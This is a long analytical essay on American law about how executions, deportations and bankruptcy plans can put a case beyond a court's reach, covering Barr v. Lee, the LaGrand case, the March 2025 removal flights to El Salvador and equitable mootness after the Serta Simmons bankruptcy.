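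The government asked the appeals court in Washington and the Supreme Court to lift the injunction. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 20A8* (2020) shows that the justices received the government's application, the prisoners' response and the government's reply that same day. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Federal Government Ends Death Penalty Hiatus with Rushed Early Morning Execution* (2020), the appeals court refused the request late in the evening and set a fast schedule for a full appeal, but that schedule ran past the first three execution dates. The authorization to execute Lee expired at midnight.

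In *Barr v. Lee* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the injunction at about 2:30 a.m. by five votes to four. The unsigned opinion still describes the execution as scheduled for "this afternoon", so the majority evidently drafted it on Monday. The five justices thought the prisoners were unlikely to win because states had used pentobarbital in more than 100 executions and the Court had never held any state's method of execution to be cruel and unusual.

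The Justice Department called the witnesses back to the prison for 4 a.m., and guards strapped Lee to a gurney. His lawyers then pointed out that an older stay, from a federal court in Arkansas, was still in force. The government first said that this stay did not prevent the execution, then filed an emergency motion to lift it, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Government Executes Daniel Lee Despite Opposition from Victims’ Family*. An appeals court lifted it at 7:36. Officials pronounced Lee dead at 8:07, UPI (2020) reported. His lawyer, Ruth Friedman, said in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2020) that he had spent four hours on the gurney, that several motions were still pending and that nobody had told his lawyers the execution was beginning.

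### What the date does to a lawsuit

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Barr v. Lee*, accused the majority of accepting an "artificial claim of urgency". The government had announced the new drug in July 2019 but did not announce the prisoners' new execution dates until June 15, 2020. The prisoners asked for an injunction four days later. The two sides filed hundreds of pages within two weeks, and Chutkan ruled within another two. The experts disagreed about pain, a question of fact that a trial would normally resolve, but no court had held a trial.

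The prisoners were partly responsible for the rush. They had first argued that the new procedure exceeded the government's authority under a federal statute, and they pressed their claim about pain only when that argument was failing. Lawyers often proceed in this order, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court had refused to let the executions go ahead while an appeals court considered the statute. But once the government had set the dates, there was no time to try the claim about pain properly.

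When the midnight deadline passed, the Bureau of Prisons gave Lee a one-page notice of a new date and went ahead with the execution. Robert Dunham, then director of the Death Penalty Information Center, argued that this violated federal regulations, but Lee had no opportunity to take the argument to a judge. Waiting would have delayed the execution by some weeks, after Lee had spent 20 years on death row.

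Lee's death made his claims moot. A prisoner's death also moots a habeas petition, which asks a court to decide whether the government is holding the prisoner lawfully, because the prisoner is no longer in custody. The exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review" does not apply, since the same person cannot face execution again.

Other prisoners can continue with the same argument. In November 2020 the appeals court in Washington ruled that Chutkan should not have dismissed the pentobarbital claim after *Barr v. Lee*. By then the government had executed seven people, including all four men covered by her July injunction. It executed six more before President Trump's first term ended. The last, Dustin Higgs, died on January 16, 2021, after the Supreme Court vacated a stay near midnight, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stays of Execution 2021*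 (2021).

### The rule against late claims

The majority in *Barr v. Lee* relied on a rule that the Court had built up over three decades. In April 1992, just before California was due to execute the double murderer Robert Alton Harris in its gas chamber, his lawyers argued that lethal gas was unconstitutionally cruel. In *Gomez v. U.S. District Court* (1992), the Supreme Court lifted a stay because Harris could have made the argument more than ten years earlier, and held that judges may weigh lateness when they decide whether to grant a stay. Federal appeals judges issued further stays that night, one of them after guards had strapped Harris into the chamber. Harris died shortly after 6 a.m., after the justices had lifted all the stays and barred other federal courts from issuing more without their permission.

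Clarence Hill sued Florida over its lethal injection drugs four days before his execution date in January 2006. He was already on the gurney with needles in his arms when the Supreme Court stayed the execution. In *Hill v. McDonough* (2006), the justices unanimously allowed this kind of lawsuit but said that filing one does not entitle a prisoner to a stay. Courts must presume strongly against a stay if the prisoner could have sued early enough for a judge to decide the case without one. Lower courts then found that Hill had sued too late, and Florida executed him that September.

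*Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) stated the rule most strongly. Russell Bucklew had a disease that caused blood-filled tumors in his throat, and he argued that Missouri's execution drug would make him choke. The Court ruled against him 5–4, more than 20 years after his crime. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that last-minute stays "should be the extreme exception, not the norm", and told courts to guard against prisoners who use them for unjustified delay. Sotomayor wrote in dissent that "there are higher values than ensuring that executions run on time."

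The rule has three main justifications. The first is finality. By the time a state sets an execution date, several courts have usually reviewed the conviction and sentence, and the public has an interest in carrying the sentence out. The second is the strain on victims' families. In December 2026, relatives of soldiers murdered at Fort Hood, Texas, were rearranging flights and hotels as courts stopped and restarted the killer's execution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fort Hood gunman asks Supreme Court to delay his execution* (2026). The third is that lawyers would have a reason to hold claims back if a late claim automatically brought a stay. Without a rule of this kind, the ordinary test would also favor nearly every prisoner, because under Judge Posner's formula a harm as great as death can outweigh a small chance of winning.

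These reasons are good when a prisoner has held an argument back, but much weaker when the basis for the claim is new. A state may change its drugs shortly before an execution, or give only a month's notice of the date. On January 23, 2019, Alabama told Domineque Ray, a Muslim, that his imam could not be with him in the execution chamber, although a Christian chaplain employed by the prison could. He sued five days later. An appeals court granted a stay, but the Supreme Court lifted it, 5–4, because he had waited too long, and Alabama executed him on February 7. Victims' interests can also weigh against carrying out an execution, as in Lee's case, where the victims' relatives opposed it.

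Nidal Hasan's case raised the question of when a claim becomes late. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and a military court sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court declined to hear his direct appeal in March 2025. President Trump approved the execution on October 2, 2026, and four days later the acting Army secretary set it for December 3. Hasan asked for a stay less than two weeks before that date, according to *Court reverses block on Nidal Hasan's Fort Hood firing squad execution* (Radcliffe and Miller, 2026).

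Government lawyers argued that Hasan could have filed a habeas petition at any time after March 2025. His lawyers answered that a military prisoner cannot go to a civilian court until the president has approved the execution, as CBS News' *Judge temporarily halts Fort Hood gunman's execution by firing squad* reports. On November 30, a federal judge in Kansas granted a stay and gave Hasan until June 2027 to file. Two days later, an appeals court lifted the stay because he had not shown that his claims were likely to succeed. The Army rescheduled the execution for December 5.

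Gutierrez, Menon and colleagues (2026) argued in their *Application for Stay of Execution* to the Supreme Court that the warning in *Bucklew* does not apply to a first habeas petition, and that the appeals court had asked Hasan to prove claims he had not yet had a chance to investigate. On December 4 the justices refused a stay in a brief order that gave no reasons and noted no dissents, according to the Great Bend Post's *Read the order* (2026).

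If Hasan's lawyers were right about when he could sue, the rule left him two months, and he can fairly be criticized for using most of that time before filing. But courts could easily say in advance that a military prisoner may, and must, file once his direct appeals end. A clear deadline would prevent tactical delay without making the outcome depend on a government's choice of execution date. On the merits, the appeals judges called one of his proposed arguments, that he had killed the soldiers to defend the Taliban, "patently frivolous".

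### Four votes and five

A prisoner may be executed before the Supreme Court hears the case, even if enough justices want to hear it. By custom, the Court takes a case if four of its nine justices want to, but a stay of execution is an order of the Court, which requires five votes.

It makes some sense to require five votes for a stay when four are enough to hear a case. If five justices have looked at the claim and think it will fail, a hearing will probably only postpone the result. But justices sometimes change their minds after full argument, so a fifth justice has sometimes supplied a "courtesy" vote for a stay. Chief Justice John Roberts did so in 2016 for Thomas Arthur, an Alabama prisoner, while saying that he did not think Arthur met the usual test. In 1992 four justices voted to hear Leonel Herrera's claim that he was innocent of murder, but no fifth justice would vote to delay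 his execution. A Texas court postponed it so that the Supreme Court could hear the case. Herrera lost, and Texas executed him in 1993.

Charles Warner and three other Oklahoma prisoners asked the Supreme Court to review the state's use of a sedative in executions. On January 15, 2015, the justices denied Warner a stay, 5–4, and Oklahoma executed him. Eight days later the Court agreed to hear the case, which it renamed after another of the prisoners, Richard Glossip. The five justices who had denied the stay then upheld the use of the drug, so a stay would probably only have delayed Warner's execution. But without one, the Court ruled on the drug after Oklahoma had already used it on him.

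Jessie Hoffman, a Buddhist, argued in March 2025 that Louisiana's plan to execute him with nitrogen gas would prevent the meditative breathing his religion required at death. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025), four justices wanted to hear his claim, but no fifth voted for a stay. Louisiana executed him the same day.

### Two men who lived to win

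Glossip managed an Oklahoma City motel whose owner, Barry Van Treese, was beaten to death in 1997. The killer, a handyman named Justin Sneed, avoided the death penalty in return for testifying that Glossip had offered him money to do it. There was little other evidence that Glossip had planned the murder. Oklahoma set nine execution dates for him.

In January 2015, the Supreme Court postponed Richard Glossip's execution while it reviewed Oklahoma's use of a sedative in lethal injections. That September, a state court granted him two more weeks, hours before he was due to die. On September 30 the justices refused a further stay, but the governor stopped the execution because the prison had received the wrong drug. None of these delays depended on proof that his trial had been unfair. That proof emerged in January 2023, when the state gave his lawyers a prosecutor's notes from 2003. The notes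 indicated that Justin Sneed, the main witness against Glossip, had seen a psychiatrist and taken lithium, and that the prosecution had let Sneed testify falsely about it.

Oklahoma's attorney general then asked the state's highest criminal court to overturn the conviction, but it refused. The Supreme Court halted Glossip's next scheduled execution 13 days beforehand and heard the case. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), it ordered a new trial because prosecutors had knowingly failed to correct Sneed's testimony. The state has said it will try Glossip for murder again, without seeking the death penalty.

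Courts cannot postpone every execution in case new evidence turns up, which is one argument for the rule against late claims. But the state had held the notes in Glossip's case for 20 years, and he lived long enough to see them because whoever supplied the execution drugs made a mistake. No one can know how often similar evidence exists in the cases of people already executed, because lawyers seldom keep looking for it and courts have no live case in which to consider it.

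Ruben Gutierrez was 20 minutes from execution in Texas in July 2024 when the Supreme Court granted a stay. He says he was outside a trailer when others robbed and killed the woman who lived there. For nearly 15 years he had sought DNA tests that might show he was ineligible for a death sentence. A federal appeals court had ruled that he lacked standing because the prosecutor would probably refuse to hand over the evidence whatever a judge said about the state's testing law.

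In *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Sotomayor wrote that a prosecutor's ability to find another excuse does not take away a prisoner's standing to challenge the first one. Similarly, in *Chafin*, the chance that Scotland would ignore an American order did not make the case moot. Gutierrez won only the right to continue his lawsuit, and he would have been executed before he could use it if the stay had come half an hour later.

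### How often the Supreme Court intervenes

American states executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009, including 19 in Florida, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). They had executed 39 more by November 2026, including 20 in Florida, according to El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026 after two carried out Thursday* (2026).

According to the Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that is critical of how states use capital punishment, the Supreme Court denied 178 applications for a stay from 2017 to 2025 and granted eight, or about 4 percent. Over the same period, it lifted 19 stays that other courts had granted and refused to lift two. Rahman (2026) reports these figures in *Supreme Court’s execution history looms over Fort Hood shooter* and quotes the center's director as saying that the Court had granted no stay since Gutierrez's.

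The center also finds that prisoners' success rate in obtaining stays fell from 9 percent in the Court's 2010 to 2017 terms to 4 percent in the next seven terms. The Court granted 40 percent of states' requests to lift a stay between 2011 and 2017, and 89 percent after Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined in October 2018.

The counts do not measure how many of the denied claims deserved a hearing. Most applicants had already lost in several courts. States made few requests, and they may choose to fight only the stays they expect to overturn. Still, the gap between 4 percent and 89 percent is too large to ignore, and the Court seldom explains individual orders. Lower courts matter as well. In Florida they stopped four of 12 scheduled executions from 2016 through 2019 and none of 16 from January 2023 to mid-2025, by Dunham's count in dppolicy's *Executions are Up but the Sky is Not Falling*.

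One recent case went the other way. In June 2026 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that executing Jeffery Lee with nitrogen would be unconstitutionally cruel. Alabama asked the Supreme Court to intervene and waited past the 6 p.m. start time for an answer. The justices refused by six votes to three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court blocks Alabama from executing inmate with nitrogen gas* (2026). Jeffery Lee had a final judgment, whereas Daniel Lee had only a temporary order based on a prediction that he would win. Vladeck pointed out that Alabama was therefore asking the Court to wipe out a completed case without the usual full review, as Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court’s Newest Emergency Docket Test* reports.

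### The LaGrand brothers

Karl and Walter LaGrand were German citizens who had lived in the United States since childhood. In 1982 they killed a bank manager during a failed robbery in Arizona, and a court sentenced both to death. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the police should have told them promptly that they could contact the German consulate. The police did not, and the consulate learned of the case from the brothers ten years later. By then American courts would not consider the violation, because the brothers had not raised it at their trial.

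Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on February 24, 1999, and set his brother Walter's execution for March 3. On the evening of March 2, Germany sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The next day, without holding a hearing, the ICJ ordered the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to keep Walter alive until it had decided the case.

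The State Department passed the ICJ's order to Arizona's governor without comment. She had already rejected her clemency board's recommendation of a 60-day reprieve. Germany also asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop the execution, but the Solicitor General told the justices that the order was not binding. The justices turned Germany down, citing its late request and doubts about whether it could sue the United States or Arizona. Arizona executed LaGrand in its gas chamber that day.

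LaGrand's death did not end the case in The Hague, because the claim belonged to Germany as a party to the treaty, and Germany continued with it. In June 2001 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated both brothers' rights and Germany's. It also held that its interim orders are legally binding, a question lawyers had debated for decades. The 1999 order had required the United States to do what it could to keep LaGrand alive, though not to guarantee his survival. Forwarding a letter without even requesting a delay did not meet that requirement.

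Germany obtained a declaration from the ICJ that the United States had broken the law, and the court accepted an American commitment to train officials in the treaty's requirements as an assurance against further violations. If American courts in future imposed severe sentences on Germans whose consular rights the police had ignored, the United States would have to review the convictions and sentences. Walter LaGrand could not benefit from such a review because he had already been executed. Germany had not asked for compensation, but the court remarked that if it had, the judges would have taken into account how little time Germany's late filing had left the Americans.

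Such orders are binding, but one did not stop an execution in Texas. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States owed a similar review to José Medellín and other Mexican prisoners. The U.S. Supreme Court held in March 2008 that state courts did not have to obey that ruling unless Congress passed a law requiring them to. In July the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to keep Medellín alive while the court considered a further request from Mexico. Congress had still not passed such a law on August 5, when the Supreme Court refused a stay by a vote of 5–4 and Texas executed him.

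## The removal flights of March 2025

A government can bring back a person it has deported, but this becomes harder once he is in another country's prison. On the weekend of March 15, 2025, the United States flew more than 260 people, mostly Venezuelans, to El Salvador, where guards locked most of them in the CECOT prison. A federal judge in Washington had ordered the government to keep some of them in U.S. custody. Roll Call's *Judge starts contempt of court process over US immigration moves* (2025) puts that group at 137, all deported under the Alien Enemies Act.

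The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". President Trump apparently signed a proclamation on Friday, March 14, declaring that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was carrying out such an incursion, but the White House did not publish it until Saturday afternoon. The five men who sued all denied belonging to the gang. A CBS investigation found that most of the men sent to CECOT under the act had no apparent criminal record, according to CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*.

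### Saturday, hour by hour

In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed the day of the removal flights. The government refused to give him the flight times, so he took them from tracking data and press reports.

| Time (Eastern) | In court | On the ground and in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five Venezuelans sue | The men are in a detention center near Harlingen, Texas |
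| Early morning | Judge learns he has the case | Officials bus scores of men to an airport and begin loading three planes |
| 9:40 a.m. | Judge issues a TRO for the five plaintiffs | Officials take several of them off the planes |
| 10:15 a.m. | Lawyers ask for a hearing and an order covering everyone in the same position | Planes still in Texas |
| 3:53 p.m. | | White House publishes the proclamation |
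| 5:00 p.m. | Hearing begins | |
| 5:22 p.m. | Judge adjourns so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights | Two planes take off, at about 5:25 and 5:45 |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Judge gives his order aloud | Both planes have left U.S. airspace, the government says |
| 7:25 p.m. | Judge issues the written order | Both planes still in the air |
| 7:36 p.m. | | Third plane takes off |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | | First two planes land in Honduras |
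| 12:10 and 12:18 a.m. | | They land in El Salvador, which takes custody of most passengers |

The court missed its best chance to stop the removals between the request at 10:15 and the hearing at 5:00. The government called a broader order "premature", an argument it made again in the ballroom case, and did not answer when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether it would halt removals before the hearing. An order keeping all the detainees in Texas until then would have delayed the government by less than a day. Boasberg had already blocked the removal of the five plaintiffs without hearing the government, but he had not yet decided whether others could join them or whether the case belonged in Washington.

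When the hearing resumed, the government's lawyer said he still had no flight details to share. He suggested he could give some in private, so Boasberg cut off the public telephone line, and the lawyer then said he had nothing to report. Boasberg ordered the government to return to the United States anyone covered by the proclamation who was on a plane. He left the method to the government, "whether turning around a plane" or not letting anyone off it. His shorter written order, issued 40 minutes later, referred to "today's hearing" and barred the government from "removing" members of the group under the proclamation.

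On Sunday morning El Salvador's president posted "Oopsie . . . Too late" above a headline about the judge's order, and the American secretary of state reposted it.

### Two readings of one word

The government does not dispute that it handed the men over hours after Boasberg's written order. It argues that it had already "removed" them when the planes left American airspace, before he gave either his spoken or his written order, so he had nothing left to forbid. It also argues that the spoken order did not bind it, and that once the planes were abroad it was acting under the president's own constitutional powers, which no judge could restrain.

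Boasberg rejected all of these arguments on April 16. He wrote that the hearing had been about custody because everyone understood that the court might be powerless once Salvadoran guards had the men. An instruction to keep passengers on a plane that had landed abroad would make no sense if removal were complete at the border. Five days before the flights, some of the same government lawyers had argued in another case that a removal is not complete until the person lawfully enters another country. The government's lawyer had understood the spoken command and passed it on, and nobody asked for clarification that night. Some passengers also came back. A Venezuelan woman and a Nicaraguan man swore that El Salvador had refused to take them and seven other women, and that the U.S. government flew all nine back.

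On this evidence, it is hard to believe that officials misunderstood what the judge wanted. But he was considering criminal contempt, which can lead to prison and requires a clear and reasonably specific order. A sentence in the written order forbidding the transfer of anyone already abroad would have removed the government's best argument.

### Contempt when the act is over

Contempt of court is disobedience of a judge's order. Civil contempt pressures someone to comply, usually through fines or jail that end when he does, so it is useful only while he can still comply. Criminal contempt punishes a completed violation. The Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders on April 7, by five votes to four, because the men should have filed habeas petitions in Texas, where the government had held them. But a court can still punish a violation of an order that is later found to be wrong, because a party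 must obey an order until a court reverses it. Without that rule, anyone who expected to win on appeal could disobey an order before the appeal was decided.

Boasberg found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt. He said it could purge the contempt, and so avoid punishment, by taking back custody of the men so that they could challenge their removal. It would not have to free them or fly them to the United States. If it declined, he would identify the officials responsible and ask for a prosecution.

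The offer gave the government another argument. JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations* reports that in August 2025 two of three appeals judges threw out the finding, partly because they thought the order was ambiguous and partly because Boasberg was using the threat of contempt "to coerce" the government after the Supreme Court had vacated the order. A judge who offers the defendant a chance to repair the damage may therefore be enforcing a vacated order, but without such an offer, contempt cannot help the people who were harmed.

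Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026) follows the case from there. In November the full appeals court let the August ruling stand, but a majority of its judges said that Boasberg could continue to investigate. The government then told him that Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, had decided not to bring the planes back. He ordered two former government lawyers to testify, but an appeals panel blocked their testimony too. On April 14, 2026, the panel voted two to one to make him end the inquiry. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that Boasberg's written order was "silent" about custody, and that his spoken remarks counted for little because he had promised to put the order in writing. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, writing that the question was whether officials had understood the order, and that they could appeal if convicted.

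Childs is right about the timing, because appeals courts seldom stop a criminal case before anyone has been charged. Marty Lederman (2026), a former Justice Department lawyer, goes further in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, arguing that senior officials planned to disable judicial review and that the panel effectively condoned it.

The full court agreed to reconsider and heard three hours of argument on September 29, 2026. The government's lawyer said that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. But the men's lawyers had pointed out in the ACLU's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the panel's ruling barred even a referral. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that many of the judges seemed skeptical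 of the government. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Even a conviction would not help the men, although it might make future officials more careful.

### What a court can order from abroad

A habeas petition depends on the judge's power over the jailer. The flights moved the men from the custody of American officials in Texas to that of Salvadoran officials, and no American judge can give those officials orders.

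An American court can still command American officials, wherever they or the prisoner may be, much as Chief Justice Roberts thought a court could command the mother in *Chafin* after she had taken her daughter to Scotland. A court may also treat a prisoner held by another country as being in American custody if an American official has the power to produce the prisoner. In either case, much depends on whether the American government could get the men back if it tried, and the government knows far more about that than the judge does.

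Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case tested how far such an order can go. Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran, lived in Maryland with his American wife and child. In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador because a gang there had threatened his family, according to Fox 5 DC's *Hearing on Kilmar Ábrego Garcia’s deportation case is abruptly canceled*. Officials put him on the third plane anyway. The government admitted an "administrative error" but said no court could make it correct the error.

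Judge Paula Xinis, in Maryland, ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's return by the end of April 7. In *Noem v. Abrego Garcia*, decided on April 10, 2025, without a noted dissent, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to "facilitate" his return and sent "effectuate" back to Xinis for clarification. The government had to facilitate his release from Salvadoran custody, handle his case as if it had never sent him to El Salvador, and tell the judge what it could about the steps it was taking. But "effectuate" might require a result that depended on a foreign government, and judges owe the president deference in foreign affairs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate statement that the government's argument would let it deport and imprison anyone, even a citizen, as long as it acted before a court could intervene.

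The government then claimed that "facilitate" meant only removing obstacles on the American side, for example by letting him in if he reached the border. An appeals court rejected this within a week, because he could not travel to the border from a Salvadoran cell. The narrow reading came from a 2012 immigration directive, which the government had issued while correcting an earlier statement to the Supreme Court.

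### The assurance in *Nken*

Before 1996, an immigrant's departure ended his appeal, and most appeals automatically postponed deportation. Congress abolished both rules. An immigrant can now keep appealing from abroad, but he needs a stay to remain in the country meanwhile. The Supreme Court set the test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). It described removal as a serious burden but "not categorically irreparable", because people who won their appeals could come back and recover their former status. The Court cited the government's statement in its brief that officials helped them return as a matter of "policy and practice".

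Immigrant groups asked for the evidence behind that sentence and had to sue to get it. The government's internal emails showed no established procedure for bringing people back. In April 2012 the Solicitor General's office wrote to the Supreme Court that it was no longer confident the process had worked as consistently as its brief implied. The office pointed to the new directive, under which the government would help people return, for example with a letter allowing them to board a flight, but would not necessarily pay the fare.

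The Court left its opinion as it was, and judges still cite the passage when they refuse stays. The legal point still holds after the correction, since some deported people do return. But a judge who relies on it should ask whether the person in the case is likely to return, because a promise to readmit him does little to help if he is in a foreign prison.

Deportation may also end a person's lawsuit. Officials deported Pedro Mendez-Lainez to Honduras despite an order from Judge Jason Pulliam in Texas. In December 2026 Pulliam criticized them, but he accepted that the violation was not deliberate and did not order Mendez-Lainez's return. He asked Mendez-Lainez's lawyers why a challenge to his detention should continue now that he had been deported, according to RadarOnline's *Trump-Appointed Judge Rebukes ICE Over 'Nearly Unimaginable' Failures* (2026).

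### What became of the men

The government claimed for two months that it could not secure Abrego Garcia's release, then brought him back on June 6, 2025, after charging him in Tennessee with smuggling migrants. A judge later dismissed the charges as retaliation for his lawsuit. The government also tried to deport him to a series of African countries where he had no ties, but Judge Xinis blocked it.

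The Supreme Court had told the government to treat Abrego Garcia as though it had never sent him to El Salvador, which left the government free to seek his removal to another country. On November 24, 2026, he left for Spain under an agreement with the government. Talking Points Memo's *A Less-Than-Satisfying End to a Landmark Trump II Legal Battle* notes that Xinis then dissolved her remaining injunctions and closed the case, and that his departure spared the government from having appeals courts judge its conduct. He had won in all three of his cases, but two of the government's appeals were still pending.

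The Venezuelans spent four months in CECOT, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them and shot them at close range with rubber bullets. In June 2025 Boasberg ordered the government to give the men deported under the proclamation a way to challenge their removal, but an appeals court suspended the order. In July El Salvador sent 252 Venezuelans home in an exchange that also freed ten Americans held in Venezuela. The Venezuelans were set free once they were home, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*.

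The exchange did not make their case moot. In December 2025 Boasberg ruled that the men had legally been in American custody all along and that the government had denied them due process. He gave it a choice between bringing them back and offering them proper hearings some other way. In February 2026 he ordered it to facilitate and pay for the return of those who had reached third countries and wanted to argue their cases in person, although it could detain them on arrival. A hearing could still clear a man of the accusation of gang membership, but after four months in CECOT he had good reason not to return to American detention to get one.

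### The order of April 19

A month after the flights, the government was preparing to deport more Venezuelans from a detention center in Anson, Texas. This time the Supreme Court blocked the deportations before anyone left the country.

Lawyers filed a habeas petition on April 16, 2025, for two detainees and for everyone in the same position. The government promised not to remove the two, and a judge refused to issue an order for them. Officials then began giving other detainees notices, in English, that they were about to be deported. On April 18 the lawyers asked the judge for an emergency order covering the whole group. They appealed when he did not rule that afternoon, and applied to the Supreme Court before the appeals court answered. At about 1 a.m. on April 19, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the justices ordered the government not to remove any member of the group "until further order of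 this Court".

Several things made this timing possible. The justices had ruled on April 7 that the government must give people notice and enough time to go to court before deporting them under the act. The notices in Anson were inadequate, but the lawyers could tell from them that removals were close. The same ruling had settled where to sue, so nobody had to argue that evening about whether the case belonged in Texas or Washington. The lawyers went to each new court before the previous one had finished. And the justices protected the whole group without first deciding whether the proclamation was legal, or even whether the men could sue together.

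Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had acted without hearing the government, before the lower courts had a fair chance to rule, and on little evidence. A government lawyer had told Boasberg that evening that no flights were planned for that day or the next. Acting so quickly has real drawbacks, and a court that regularly worked this way would make mistakes. But the men were already in detention, so an order issued in error would only have kept them there a little longer, while refusing to issue one might have wrongly put them in a foreign prison permanently.

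On May 16 seven justices extended the protection. They noted that the government had said it could not bring Abrego Garcia back, and treated this as a reason to keep the men in Texas until courts had heard them. They also cited evidence, some of which they had not seen in April, that officials had driven detainees to an airport on the afternoon of April 18 and later returned them to the detention center.

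## Serta Simmons and bankruptcy plans already carried out

Judges in the removal cases doubted whether they could still help men in a foreign prison, but the money and shares in a large corporate bankruptcy usually stay within reach of American courts. An appeals court could order people to return much of what they received under the plan. Under the doctrine of equitable mootness, judges often refuse to do so because lenders, suppliers and employees have relied on the plan by the time of the appeal.

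### What happens when a plan takes effect

Chapter 11 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a company that cannot pay its debts keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. The company usually proposes a plan that sorts creditors into classes and gives each class cash, new debt, shares or nothing. Creditors who will not receive full payment can generally vote on the plan. If it meets the Code's requirements, a bankruptcy judge confirms it, and it then binds even creditors who voted against it. Opponents normally have 14 days to seek a stay before the company can act on the confirmation order, but the judge can shorten or waive that period. In February 2021, the department store chain Belk entered and left Chapter 11 in about a day.

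The main transactions take place on the plan's effective date, and each is hard to reverse. The company cancels its old shares and issues new ones, often to former lenders, who may sell them to investors who had no part in the case. New lenders base their loans on what the company will owe under the plan, so reviving the old debts would expose them to more risk than they agreed to. The company pays cash to hundreds or thousands of creditors, who spend it. People also give up their right to sue one another, sometimes in return for money that the company has already passed on to someone else.

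The mattress maker Serta Simmons carried out its bankruptcy plan in 2023. Its *Brief in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court more than two years later, states that the company had appointed a new board, paid old creditors and taken out new loans, and that customers and suppliers had dealt with it on the assumption that the plan was final.

The Code has a term for a plan that has reached this stage, substantial consummation. Citadel Equity Fund and AG Centre Street Partnership's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) sets out its three parts:

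1. the transfer of all or substantially all of the property that the plan proposes to transfer;
2. the takeover, by the company or its successor, of the business or of the management of substantially all the property the plan deals with;
3. the start of distributions to creditors.

Distributions need only have started, so a company can reach substantial consummation on the effective date even if some creditors will wait years for their last payment. After that, the company can no longer modify its plan. The Code does not bar an appeals court from changing the plan, and judges developed equitable mootness on their own.

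### Three tests for the same problem

In 1981 the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed an appeal against the reorganization of Roberts Farms, a California agricultural company. The opponents had not pursued a stay, and the company had carried out much of its plan. The court wrote that undoing those transactions would create an "unmanageable, uncontrollable situation" for the bankruptcy judge. It treated the appeal as a case of ordinary mootness and relied partly on a rule that protected people who had bought property in good faith.

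Later courts applied the idea to whole plans, even where some relief was plainly possible. Judge Frank Easterbrook objected to the name in 1994 because it confuses a court's inability to change the outcome with its unwillingness to do so. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine, but Olivia Maier, a law clerk at a North Carolina bankruptcy court, reported in a June 2025 survey in the *ABI Journal* that every federal appeals court had adopted it.

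The circuits consider much the same factors: whether the opponent got a stay or at least tried to, whether the company has substantially consummated the plan, and whether relief would hurt people who are not in court or make the plan collapse. They differ in what they presume and in which side must overcome that presumption.

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, presumes that an appeal is equitably moot once the company has substantially consummated its plan. The appellant can overcome the presumption only by showing all of the following:

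1. the court can still order some effective relief;
2. that relief will not prevent the company's recovery;
3. it will not unravel intricate transactions;
4. the people it would hurt know about the appeal and have had a chance to take part;
5. the appellant diligently sought a stay.

The fifth condition matters most. In the bankruptcy of the telecommunications company Windstream, the creditor GLM DFW had not asked for a stay or a faster appeal. Reversal might have revived claims worth tens of millions of dollars and forced creditors to return money they had received more than a year before. The Second Circuit conceded that none of this was certain, but Maier notes that the court made GLM bear the burden of the uncertainty.

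In the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware and New Jersey, judges presume that they will decide the appeal, and anyone who wants it dismissed must show why it should be. The judges first ask whether the company has substantially consummated the plan. If it has, they ask whether relief would "fatally scramble" the plan or significantly harm outsiders who justifiably relied on it. A person who received more than the law allows cannot keep the excess merely because he relied on it, since that reliance was not justified.

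In 2015, the Third Circuit applied this test to two appeals from the bankruptcy of the Tribune newspaper company. The hedge fund Aurelius, a creditor, wanted to throw out a settlement central to the plan, and the court dismissed its appeal as equitably moot. Another group of creditors argued that the plan gave a different class money that belonged to the group under an earlier contract. The court let the second appeal go ahead because it could move that money between the classes without changing the rest of the plan.

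To decide whether an appeal is equitably moot, the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, weighs three factors: whether the plan's opponent obtained a stay, whether the company has substantially consummated the plan, and whether relief would affect absent parties or the plan's success. It considers each claim separately, "with a scalpel rather than an axe", a phrase other circuits have borrowed.

### Krause and Ambro

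In 1996, the Third Circuit voted seven to six to adopt equitable mootness in the Continental Airlines bankruptcy. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, wrote in dissent that he was "puzzled and troubled" by its refusal to decide a live dispute. In 2015, two judges who had since joined the court took up the argument.

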